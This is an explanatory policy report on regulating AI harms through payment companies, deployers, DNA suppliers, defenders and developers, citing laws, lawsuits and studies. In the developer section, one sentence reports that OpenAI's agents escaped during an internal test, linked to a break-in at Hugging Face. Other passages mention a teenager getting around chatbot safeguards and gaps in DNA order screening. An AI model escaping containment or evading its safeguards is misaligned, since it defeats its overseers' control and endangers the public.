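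Lawful adult content is especially likely to be blocked along with abusive content. An artist may want to draw nudes, a couple may edit their own pictures, and many AI pornography services generate images of people who do not exist. A payment company gains little from separating these customers from nudifiers and risks bad publicity if it makes a mistake, so it may refuse everything sexual. Deadlines for removing images create a similar incentive. A platform that is penalized for leaving up an illegal image, but not for deleting a lawful one, will tend to delete in doubtful cases.

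Rules can reduce this problem by focusing on consent rather than nudity. A service that invites customers to upload a photograph and undress "any woman" is openly advertising images made without consent, so its host and payment company can drop it with little risk to lawful expression. General image editors deserve more care, including a clear explanation of what they did wrong and a chance to appeal.

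Court orders protect better against abuse of the power to cut off a service than a company's private decision does, because a British court must find that the cutoff is proportionate. But they take longer, and a victim may not be able to wait. For general-purpose products, a sensible compromise is to demand specific changes before threatening removal. Apple did this with Grok, and people who used the app for other purposes could keep using it.

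## Companies that build products on AI models

Deployers, the companies that build products on AI models, decide what a product is for, who may use it and what happens when it goes wrong. An app store can demand changes to an app, but the company that built it has to make them. The case for regulating deployers is strongest when the harm is unintended and comes from error or poor design.

### The case for regulating deployers

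A company that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for hospitals or banks knows who will use the tool and what a serious mistake would look like. It can test the tool on realistic cases and count the mistakes.

Medicine, lending, insurance and employment already have regulators with inspectors, legal powers and decades of experience with harm in their fields. An agency can judge whether a lender unlawfully rejected applicants without knowing how the lender's model was trained.

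Some harms are hard to measure even when the use is known. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 40 of 100 from another. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it selects applicants from the first group at one and a half times the rate of the second. It would have to make errors to select from both groups at the same rate. A regulator must choose a definition of fairness before it can say whether the tool discriminates.

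### A hospital note-taking tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The researcher Benjamin Laufer uses a similar example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The developer of the underlying model decides on training, general testing, safeguards and documentation. The software company decides how to adapt the model and test it in clinics, how people will review its output, and how to monitor errors.

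A hypothetical example shows how the two sets of choices combine. The tool drafts 100,000 notes a year, 2% of drafts contain a serious error such as a wrong dose, and doctors catch 80% of these errors. That leaves 400 notes with a serious error. If the software company links every dose in the draft to the matching moment in the recording, doctors might catch 90% of the errors, leaving 200 such notes. The same number would remain if the developer instead halved the model's error rate, and 100 would remain if both acted.

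The argument for intervening at the deployer works well here, because the software company can measure errors by comparing drafts with recordings and has a contract with every hospital that uses the tool. Hospitals can refuse to buy a tool that lacks good test results. Medical regulators are less certain to be involved, because software that only writes notes may not count as a medical device.

### A companion chatbot

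A companion chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. Its deployer writes the character's personality, decides how much it remembers, and can see when a user has spent six hours talking to it about wanting to die. A developer that only supplies the model through an API sees the same words but may not know the user's age or what the product is for.

The deployer can also act quickly. In November 2025, Character.AI, a popular service of this kind, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Some of those users probably moved to other chatbots.

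However, companion chatbots fit the rest of the argument less well. A wrong dose can be identified as an error regardless of the outcome, but a chatbot's contribution to a suicide is hard to separate from illness, family trouble and other factors in the person's life. No sector regulator has traditionally supervised products like these. The features that make a companion risky for a lonely teenager, such as constant affection and prolonged conversations, may also be the ones that keep customers paying. The maker of a medical note-taking tool faces much less conflict between safety and revenue, because hospitals want accurate notes.

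Since January 2026, California law has required companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break and tell them that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties suit the deployer because they concern the product's design and its users.

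### What deployers can't do

Deployers are numerous and often small. Suppose 2,000 companies build medical products on models from five developers, and an agency can carry out 50 inspections a year. It could inspect each deployer once every 40 years or each developer ten times a year. Strict testing rules could also drive out small companies and leave the market to a few large ones.

Deployers also know little about the models they use. Laufer notes that the medical software company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If that model is hosted, the developer may replace it after the deployer finishes testing, so a note-taking tool that passed its clinical tests in March could make different mistakes in April. The deployer can avoid this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but then it has to find and fix problems itself.

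The most serious limitation of duties on deployers is in preventing deliberate misuse. These duties can make a legitimate image editor safer, but they do not apply to people who run an open model themselves, whether to make deepfakes, attack a network or work on a pathogen. Nudifier companies are deployers, but they do not want to prevent the harm their products cause.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

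Rules for deployers can also change what developers do. Laufer compares them to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on suppliers. Suppliers might then relax their own checks because they expect restaurants to catch any problems.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this idea as a mathematical game. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

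In the simplest version, a developer first makes a model with a certain level of safety, and a deployer can then add more. Suppose that the revenue from the finished product equals its final level of safety, that the two firms split it equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution. If the developer contributes *a* and the deployer contributes *b*, they earn

developer: ½(a + b) − a²

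deployer: ½(a + b) − b².

With no regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. A small increase in *b* earns the deployer half the increase and costs it 2*b* times the increase, so the deployer stops when 2*b* = ½, or *b* = 0.25. The same calculation gives *a* = 0.25 for the developer. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.45. The product is already at 0.50, but the requirement causes its safety to fall to 0.45. If the developer contributes nothing, the deployer has to reach 0.45 alone to stay in business. The developer then receives half of 0.45, or 0.225, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The deployer is left with 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225, which is still better than leaving the market, so it complies.

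The table shows the results of this and other rules. "Product" means the minimum that the deployer's finished product must meet, and "model" means the minimum that what the developer hands over must meet.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
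| Product 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Model 0.30, product 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a rule for the deployer alone makes the product less safe if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer doesn't change its behaviour because it would earn less by contributing nothing than it does now. Above 0.50, the product is safer than it would be without a rule, but the developer can leave nearly all the work to the deployer. At 0.60, the deployer makes no profit.

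In the theoretical model, a rule for the developer alone never backfires, but rules for both firms can if the developer's minimum is too low. For example, with minimums of 0.10 for the AI model and 0.45 for the product, the developer would contribute only 0.10 and final safety would again be 0.45.

Well-chosen rules for both the developer and the deployer make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. Each firm normally ignores the half of the revenue from its effort that goes to the other, so both put in too little effort. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer acts last and would earn more by breaking its promise. The developer expects this, so it doesn't keep its own promise either. A legal minimum makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

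In the first version of the paper, the firms learn the rule and then bargain over the revenue split. The revised version fixes an equal split for this main example and tests bargaining separately, in 49,686 simulated games. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods tested, so letting the firms negotiate does not remove the problem. In the first version, weak rules backfire over a wider range when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue, which is a concern if a few developers have most of the bargaining power.

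### How far the model applies

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, neither firm invests in safety without a rule, so a rule cannot reduce that investment. Hospitals pay for accurate notes, but the victims of a deepfake or cyberattack are usually not customers of the product that harmed them, so the market rewards firms much less for protecting them. Weak rules are therefore less likely to reduce safety for these harms, although they may still achieve little.

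The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can increase. In the note-taking example, the software company cannot make up for every weakness in the underlying AI model, however much it spends. A developer that knows this may be less able to cut back on safety, because some deployers would be unable to comply and would stop buying. However, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployer may reduce the safety it inherits when it fine-tunes the AI model.

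The main analysis has one developer and one deployer, and the researchers leave competition within each group for future work. A deployer that can choose among several developers might switch if one of them cut back on safety, which would make regulation less likely to backfire. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that firms comply or leave the market, but many laws require notices and documents without setting a minimum level of safety. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It is best used as a warning to check how developers will react before passing a rule for deployers.

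### How the EU divides the duties

The EU and Colorado both spread duties across several companies, but they use different names for them. Take a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on another company's model and sells it to employers:

| Company | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Covered only if it designed or marketed the model for such decisions |
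| Maker of the ranking tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer |
| Employer using the tool | Deployer | Deployer |

Under the AI Act, the model's provider must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the largest models have further duties. The tool's provider must manage risks, check data quality, test the tool's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and tell its workers about it.

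A company that modifies someone else's model may become a model provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on a hospital's records might take 10²⁰, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for the changes it made.

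This threshold spares small companies from documenting a model they did not train. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

Under the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants could become a provider. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

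The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. But in 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Those for hiring, credit and similar uses now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Until then, the EU has rules for developers but not most of the matching rules for deployers. The backfiring model gives no reason to think this order is dangerous, but hiring tools will go without some of their most specific safeguards until December 2027.

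A companion chatbot is not automatically high-risk under the Act, but its provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April during a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

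The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services. The maker of such a tool must tell the organisations that use it about its purpose, the kinds of data that went into it and its known limits. The maker must also notify them of important updates, which helps when a model changes after testing.

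An employer that uses the tool must tell applicants about it in advance. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must not simply accept its output.

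These duties make bad decisions easier to discover, but they do not set a minimum level of safety or accuracy. An employer could comply with all of them and still use a poor tool, unless existing discrimination law prevented it.

Neither earlier example fits the law well. A note-taking tool that only summarises information for a person to review is probably exempt, unless it also produces something like a score or recommendation that influences a decision about care. A companion chatbot makes no decision about a job or a loan. General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. If an employer uses one to rank applicants anyway, the exemption no longer seems to apply. The employer would then have duties to the applicants but might have no right to documentation from the chatbot's developer.

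The law also divides liability for discrimination between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. If a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 70% at fault and the deployer 30%, the developer pays $700,000 and the deployer pays $300,000. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, so Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises developers to state the intended uses clearly.

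Companies cannot undo this division by contract. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that Colorado's law voids clauses in which one company agrees to cover liability for another company's discrimination. Without this ban, a large supplier could give a small customer a contract that makes the customer pay for everything. The ban protects the customer but also rules out some sensible agreements.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, although people can still sue under existing discrimination laws. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the state acts, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

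The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending challenge by xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

The state also has a law on chatbots, and the attorney general's office has drafted rules for both laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, want stronger rules. The Chamber's complaint about timing is reasonable, since companies may see the final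 text only shortly before they have to follow it.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Families have sued without waiting for these laws. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where both had worked.

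In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss the case. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the US Constitution. She also ruled that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it promised the customer nothing.

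Google argued that it had not built or run the app, but the judge allowed claims against it to go ahead, including one that it had supplied a component of a defective product. A company further up the supply chain may therefore have to defend itself in court over a deployer's design if it was closely involved in building the product. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so it is not known how a jury would have divided the blame.

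In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI both developed the model and runs the chatbot, so it cannot blame a separate deployer or supplier. It responded that Adam had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

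That defence would be stronger against a hacker who had tricked the model than against the family of a teenager in crisis. The company could expect some users to be suicidal and could see the conversations, while the boy was in a poor position to protect himself. If liability goes to the least-cost avoider, it should usually go to the company in such a case. It is much harder to prove that a different design would have saved him.

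If the deployer is a start-up that cannot pay, allowing claims against a supplier that helped design the product gives families a better chance of compensation. It also gives the supplier a reason to check what its partners are building. But extending such claims to every developer that sells API access would go too far. A developer that could be liable for any product built on its model might accept only large, well-insured customers, even if a small company had made the safer chatbot.

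## Users, targets and physical bottlenecks

Rules for deployers do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, but three places to intervene remain outside the AI industry. The police can punish the user, the target can prepare for an attack, and suppliers can refuse to sell the physical materials an attack requires. Some people think these are the best places to intervene even when an AI company could also act, because they work whichever model the attacker used.

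In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues call such measures adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, which includes adapting to warming as well as cutting emissions. They expect controls on AI models to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

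Adaptation can take effect before, during or after an attack. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to shut down a city's power grid. Avoidance makes the group less likely to try, for example because countries have agreed to work together to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example because the grid's operator has used AI to find and fix flaws in its software. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example because hospitals have backup power.

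Remedies for an engineered virus would be slow to reach people. Even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Biosecurity specialists therefore put much of their effort into keeping attackers from getting the materials to make such a virus.

### Synthetic DNA as a choke point

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on that material. Biological weapons have no ingredient as rare as enriched uranium, but synthetic DNA may come closest.

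Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make whatever sequence the customer specifies. They use it to develop vaccines, tests and drugs, but the same service could help someone who wants a dangerous virus and has no natural sample of it. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost scientists $300,000 in 2002. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the price of equivalent material today at under $1,000.

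IFP, a Washington think tank that wants mandatory screening of DNA orders, worked with research partners to assess more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic virus needs synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for certain pathogens. An order for DNA also shows what the customer wants to make, unlike a sale of pipettes. DNA long enough to contain a whole gene is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the EU.

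DNA suppliers are therefore better placed to recognise misuse than the banks that served spammers, but there are many more of them. Synthetic DNA is also not strictly necessary, since Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relaying reporting by *Science*). No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, so the argument for guarding this step is based on what AI might soon make possible.

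### How suppliers check an order

Five leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for screening orders, which *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes. Software compares each ordered sequence, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and other genetic sequences. A human expert reviews any match, then accepts the order, asks for more information about the customer, or rejects it.

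Checking the sequence is not enough, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may order the same one. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree that suppliers should also verify every customer's identity. If an order includes a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent, the supplier should also establish that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. Suppliers refuse suspicious orders and, when appropriate, report them. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that governments then have to find out whether someone dangerous is behind those orders.

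IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy.

AI also makes screening harder. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools can design proteins that keep their function but differ too much from known ones for ordinary screening software to detect. Major suppliers have updated their software in response, with mixed results. IFP considers this problem less urgent because some suppliers don't screen at all, so an attacker doesn't need to evade the software.

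### How much of the market screens

Estimates of how many suppliers screen vary widely. The consortium's 36 members make up about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true because a few large companies make most of the sales. The number of companies matters more than market share to someone looking for a supplier that doesn't screen.

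Consortium members do not always screen orders well either. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza genome to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. IFP, apparently referring to the same test, says that experts hotly debated its method but that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion.

IFP argues that screening could work well if about 80% of suppliers did it. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, 80% of suppliers screen, and screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, the attacker has a 28% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If a refusal leads to a visit from the police, the plan probably ends there. If nobody follows up, the attacker can keep trying and has an 81% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.72⁵). Reporting suspicious orders is therefore at least as important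 as refusing them.

The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. If attackers know of even one capable supplier that does not screen, the other suppliers' checks will not stop them.

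### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

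The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Gronvall worries about the many older machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but doesn't require them to.

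The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also criticises the 50-nucleotide minimum for leaving out shorter pieces. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is unsure whether NIST will get the money for all its new work.

The policy's list of certified suppliers may undermine deterrence. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list, which researchers need in order to comply. But IFP had warned in June that naming the suppliers that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. Some unlisted suppliers will screen anyway, so attackers will still face a little uncertainty. A law that covered every supplier would largely solve this problem.

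Congress has two bills on mandatory screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into a law for the whole market. Major American suppliers support such a law because companies that skip the checks can undercut them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among them, according to IFP. An AI company gives up little by supporting duties for another industry, but that does not make the duties a bad idea.

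Rules elsewhere were weaker or unfinished in June 2026, when Zakaria and colleagues compared them. Britain had voluntary guidance, while the EU and New Zealand were considering binding laws. Large parts of the market in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America had no explicit requirement to screen.

### What novices could do with AI in 2025

Someone who obtains the DNA still needs practical skill as well as knowledge to turn it into a working virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus that researchers use to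 carry genes into cells.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

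AI may have provided a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

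So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone.

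The age of the models is now a bigger limitation. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which held participants back in the DNA assembly task. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

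The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into virologists in two months. It does not support relaxing safeguards on much stronger models, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers. If AI does reduce the need for practical skill, controlling DNA orders will become more important.

### Using the delay to prepare

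Cyberattacks have no physical bottleneck comparable to the DNA order. The attacker needs a computer, a connection and a weakness in the target's systems, and defenders can remove only the weakness.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments cannot indefinitely prevent a dangerous AI capability from spreading. As matching a given level of ability takes less computing power, a government would have to control smaller and smaller computers. Toner asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons that needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

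She proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Governments could help power grid and hospital operators rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive software with the best models, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, her examples include DNA screening, broadly effective vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, though she stresses that she is not an expert in either field.

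Toner accepts some restrictions. Keeping a new model private for a while lengthens the buffer, and so does predicting a capability before it arrives. On this view, withholding a model's weights can be worthwhile even if others will catch up, as long as someone uses the extra months.

For hacking, those months may be few, since AISI put open models only four to seven months behind closed ones. Suppose an open model can find a software flaw five months after a leading model can, and the software company releases a fix after one month. Users then have four months to install it. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the fix each month, about 6% are still vulnerable when the open model arrives (0.5⁴). If only 5% get it each month, as might happen with old hospital equipment, 81% are still vulnerable (0.95⁴). These rates are invented, but they show how much the benefit of a delay depends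 on how quickly an organisation installs fixes.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once.

### Early access for defenders

Developers can lengthen the buffer for some defenders by giving them a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected technology companies and other organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives approved defenders less restricted models.

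Early access is most valuable for software that many people use. A team that finds and fixes a flaw in a popular browser can protect millions of people outside the programme. Early access does much less for a hospital that runs old, customised software and has no one to install updates.

A published fix can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed. So a programme that finds thousands of flaws gives attackers thousands of fixes to study, and users have to install those fixes faster than before.

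An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency patches on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

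This partly supports the preparation argument. The defenders found the flaws and had fixes ready before any known mass attack. A few programmers could write the fixes, but everyone who ran an affected website had to install them. Well-staffed organisations could restrict their sites in the meantime, though this would somewhat inconvenience visitors. It is unclear whether quick updates, the difficulty of the attack or luck prevented something worse, and five days is too short to judge what happened to sites that were slow to update.

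### Harms that targets cannot prevent

The victim of a sexual deepfake can do almost nothing to protect herself in advance. She would have to keep every photograph of her face away from classmates and off the internet, and the deepfake is removed only after other people have seen it. Adaptation is a poor substitute here for image generators that refuse to make such images.

Relying on targets can also be unfair. When an AI company releases a model that makes hacking cheaper, the company earns the revenue and a hospital pays for better security. The hospital may still be the least-cost avoider if it only has to install a free update. That is a reason for the hospital to act, but not to bear the whole cost. Governments could pay for upgrades at essential services, or require developers to contribute. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes that spread the costs of attacks more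 widely.

DNA screening raises the same issue. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would benefit society by £3.50 for every £1 it cost. Suppliers and their customers would pay most of that cost, while the benefit would go to everyone who avoided a pandemic, which explains why many suppliers have not volunteered to screen.

Even cheap precautions spread slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The NCSC's findings on recent AI-assisted attacks suggest that many victims needed to follow old advice more than they needed new technology. A few extra months of warning will not help an organisation much if it has already ignored warnings for years.

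### Deterring users

Punishing users targets the people who choose to cause harm and leaves everyone else free to use AI. It prevents harm only if those people expect to get caught. If the chance of conviction is 2%, a criminal who expects to earn $100,000 from hacking would be deterred only by a penalty worse than losing $5 million. Longer sentences can't easily make up for such low odds, especially when the hacker lives in a country that will not extradite him.

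Deterrence is more likely to work against deepfakes in schools. The person responsible is often a classmate or acquaintance, and the victim may be able to guess who had the original photograph. Clear rules and a prompt response from schools and police could therefore deter some teenagers, although a response as slow as the one alleged in the Pennsylvania case would lead them to expect little risk of punishment.

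For biological attacks, deterrence depends on tracing a pathogen to whoever made it. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat such attribution as a deterrent in its own right. The American requirement to keep DNA order records for eight years could help investigators if the attacker bought from a supplier that keeps them. But the threat of prison would do little to deter someone willing to die in the attack, and a conviction would not stop a virus already spreading.

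## Laws aimed at developers and their models

Police often cannot find the person who misused an AI model, but the company that trained it is usually easy to find. The developers of the most capable models have offices, revenue and lawyers, and many depend on customers in countries with strong courts. Lawmakers who want to regulate developers have to choose a trigger, the fact that brings someone under the rules. The trigger can be a feature of the model, a feature of the company, or how people use the model.

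### Model, company or use

Laws with a model trigger usually cover any model that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's threshold is ten times as high. A common estimate for a language model is

6 × weights used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data.

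The best argument for computing thresholds is that a developer can work out whether a model will cross one before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The thresholds are also easy to apply, and they exempt the thousands of companies that never train anything so large.

But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Lawmakers would have to lower them to keep covering equally capable models, but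 raise them to keep covering only the leading developers.

Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules apply to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a rule that took effect only when a developer released a model would have come too late.

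The main objection to a spending threshold is that the companies that spend the most are not always the dangerous ones. A small team that distills or fine-tunes someone else's model could spend far less than $1 billion, while a large company with harmless products might have to comply.

Others would regulate how the technology is used rather than the technology itself, through the agencies that already supervise fields such as banking and medicine. This suits harms that depend on context. But rules on use reach developers only indirectly, and weak ones can lead developers to do less, as in the model of backfiring regulation in the discussion of deployers. Rules on use would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were not part of anyone's product.

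### California's SB 53

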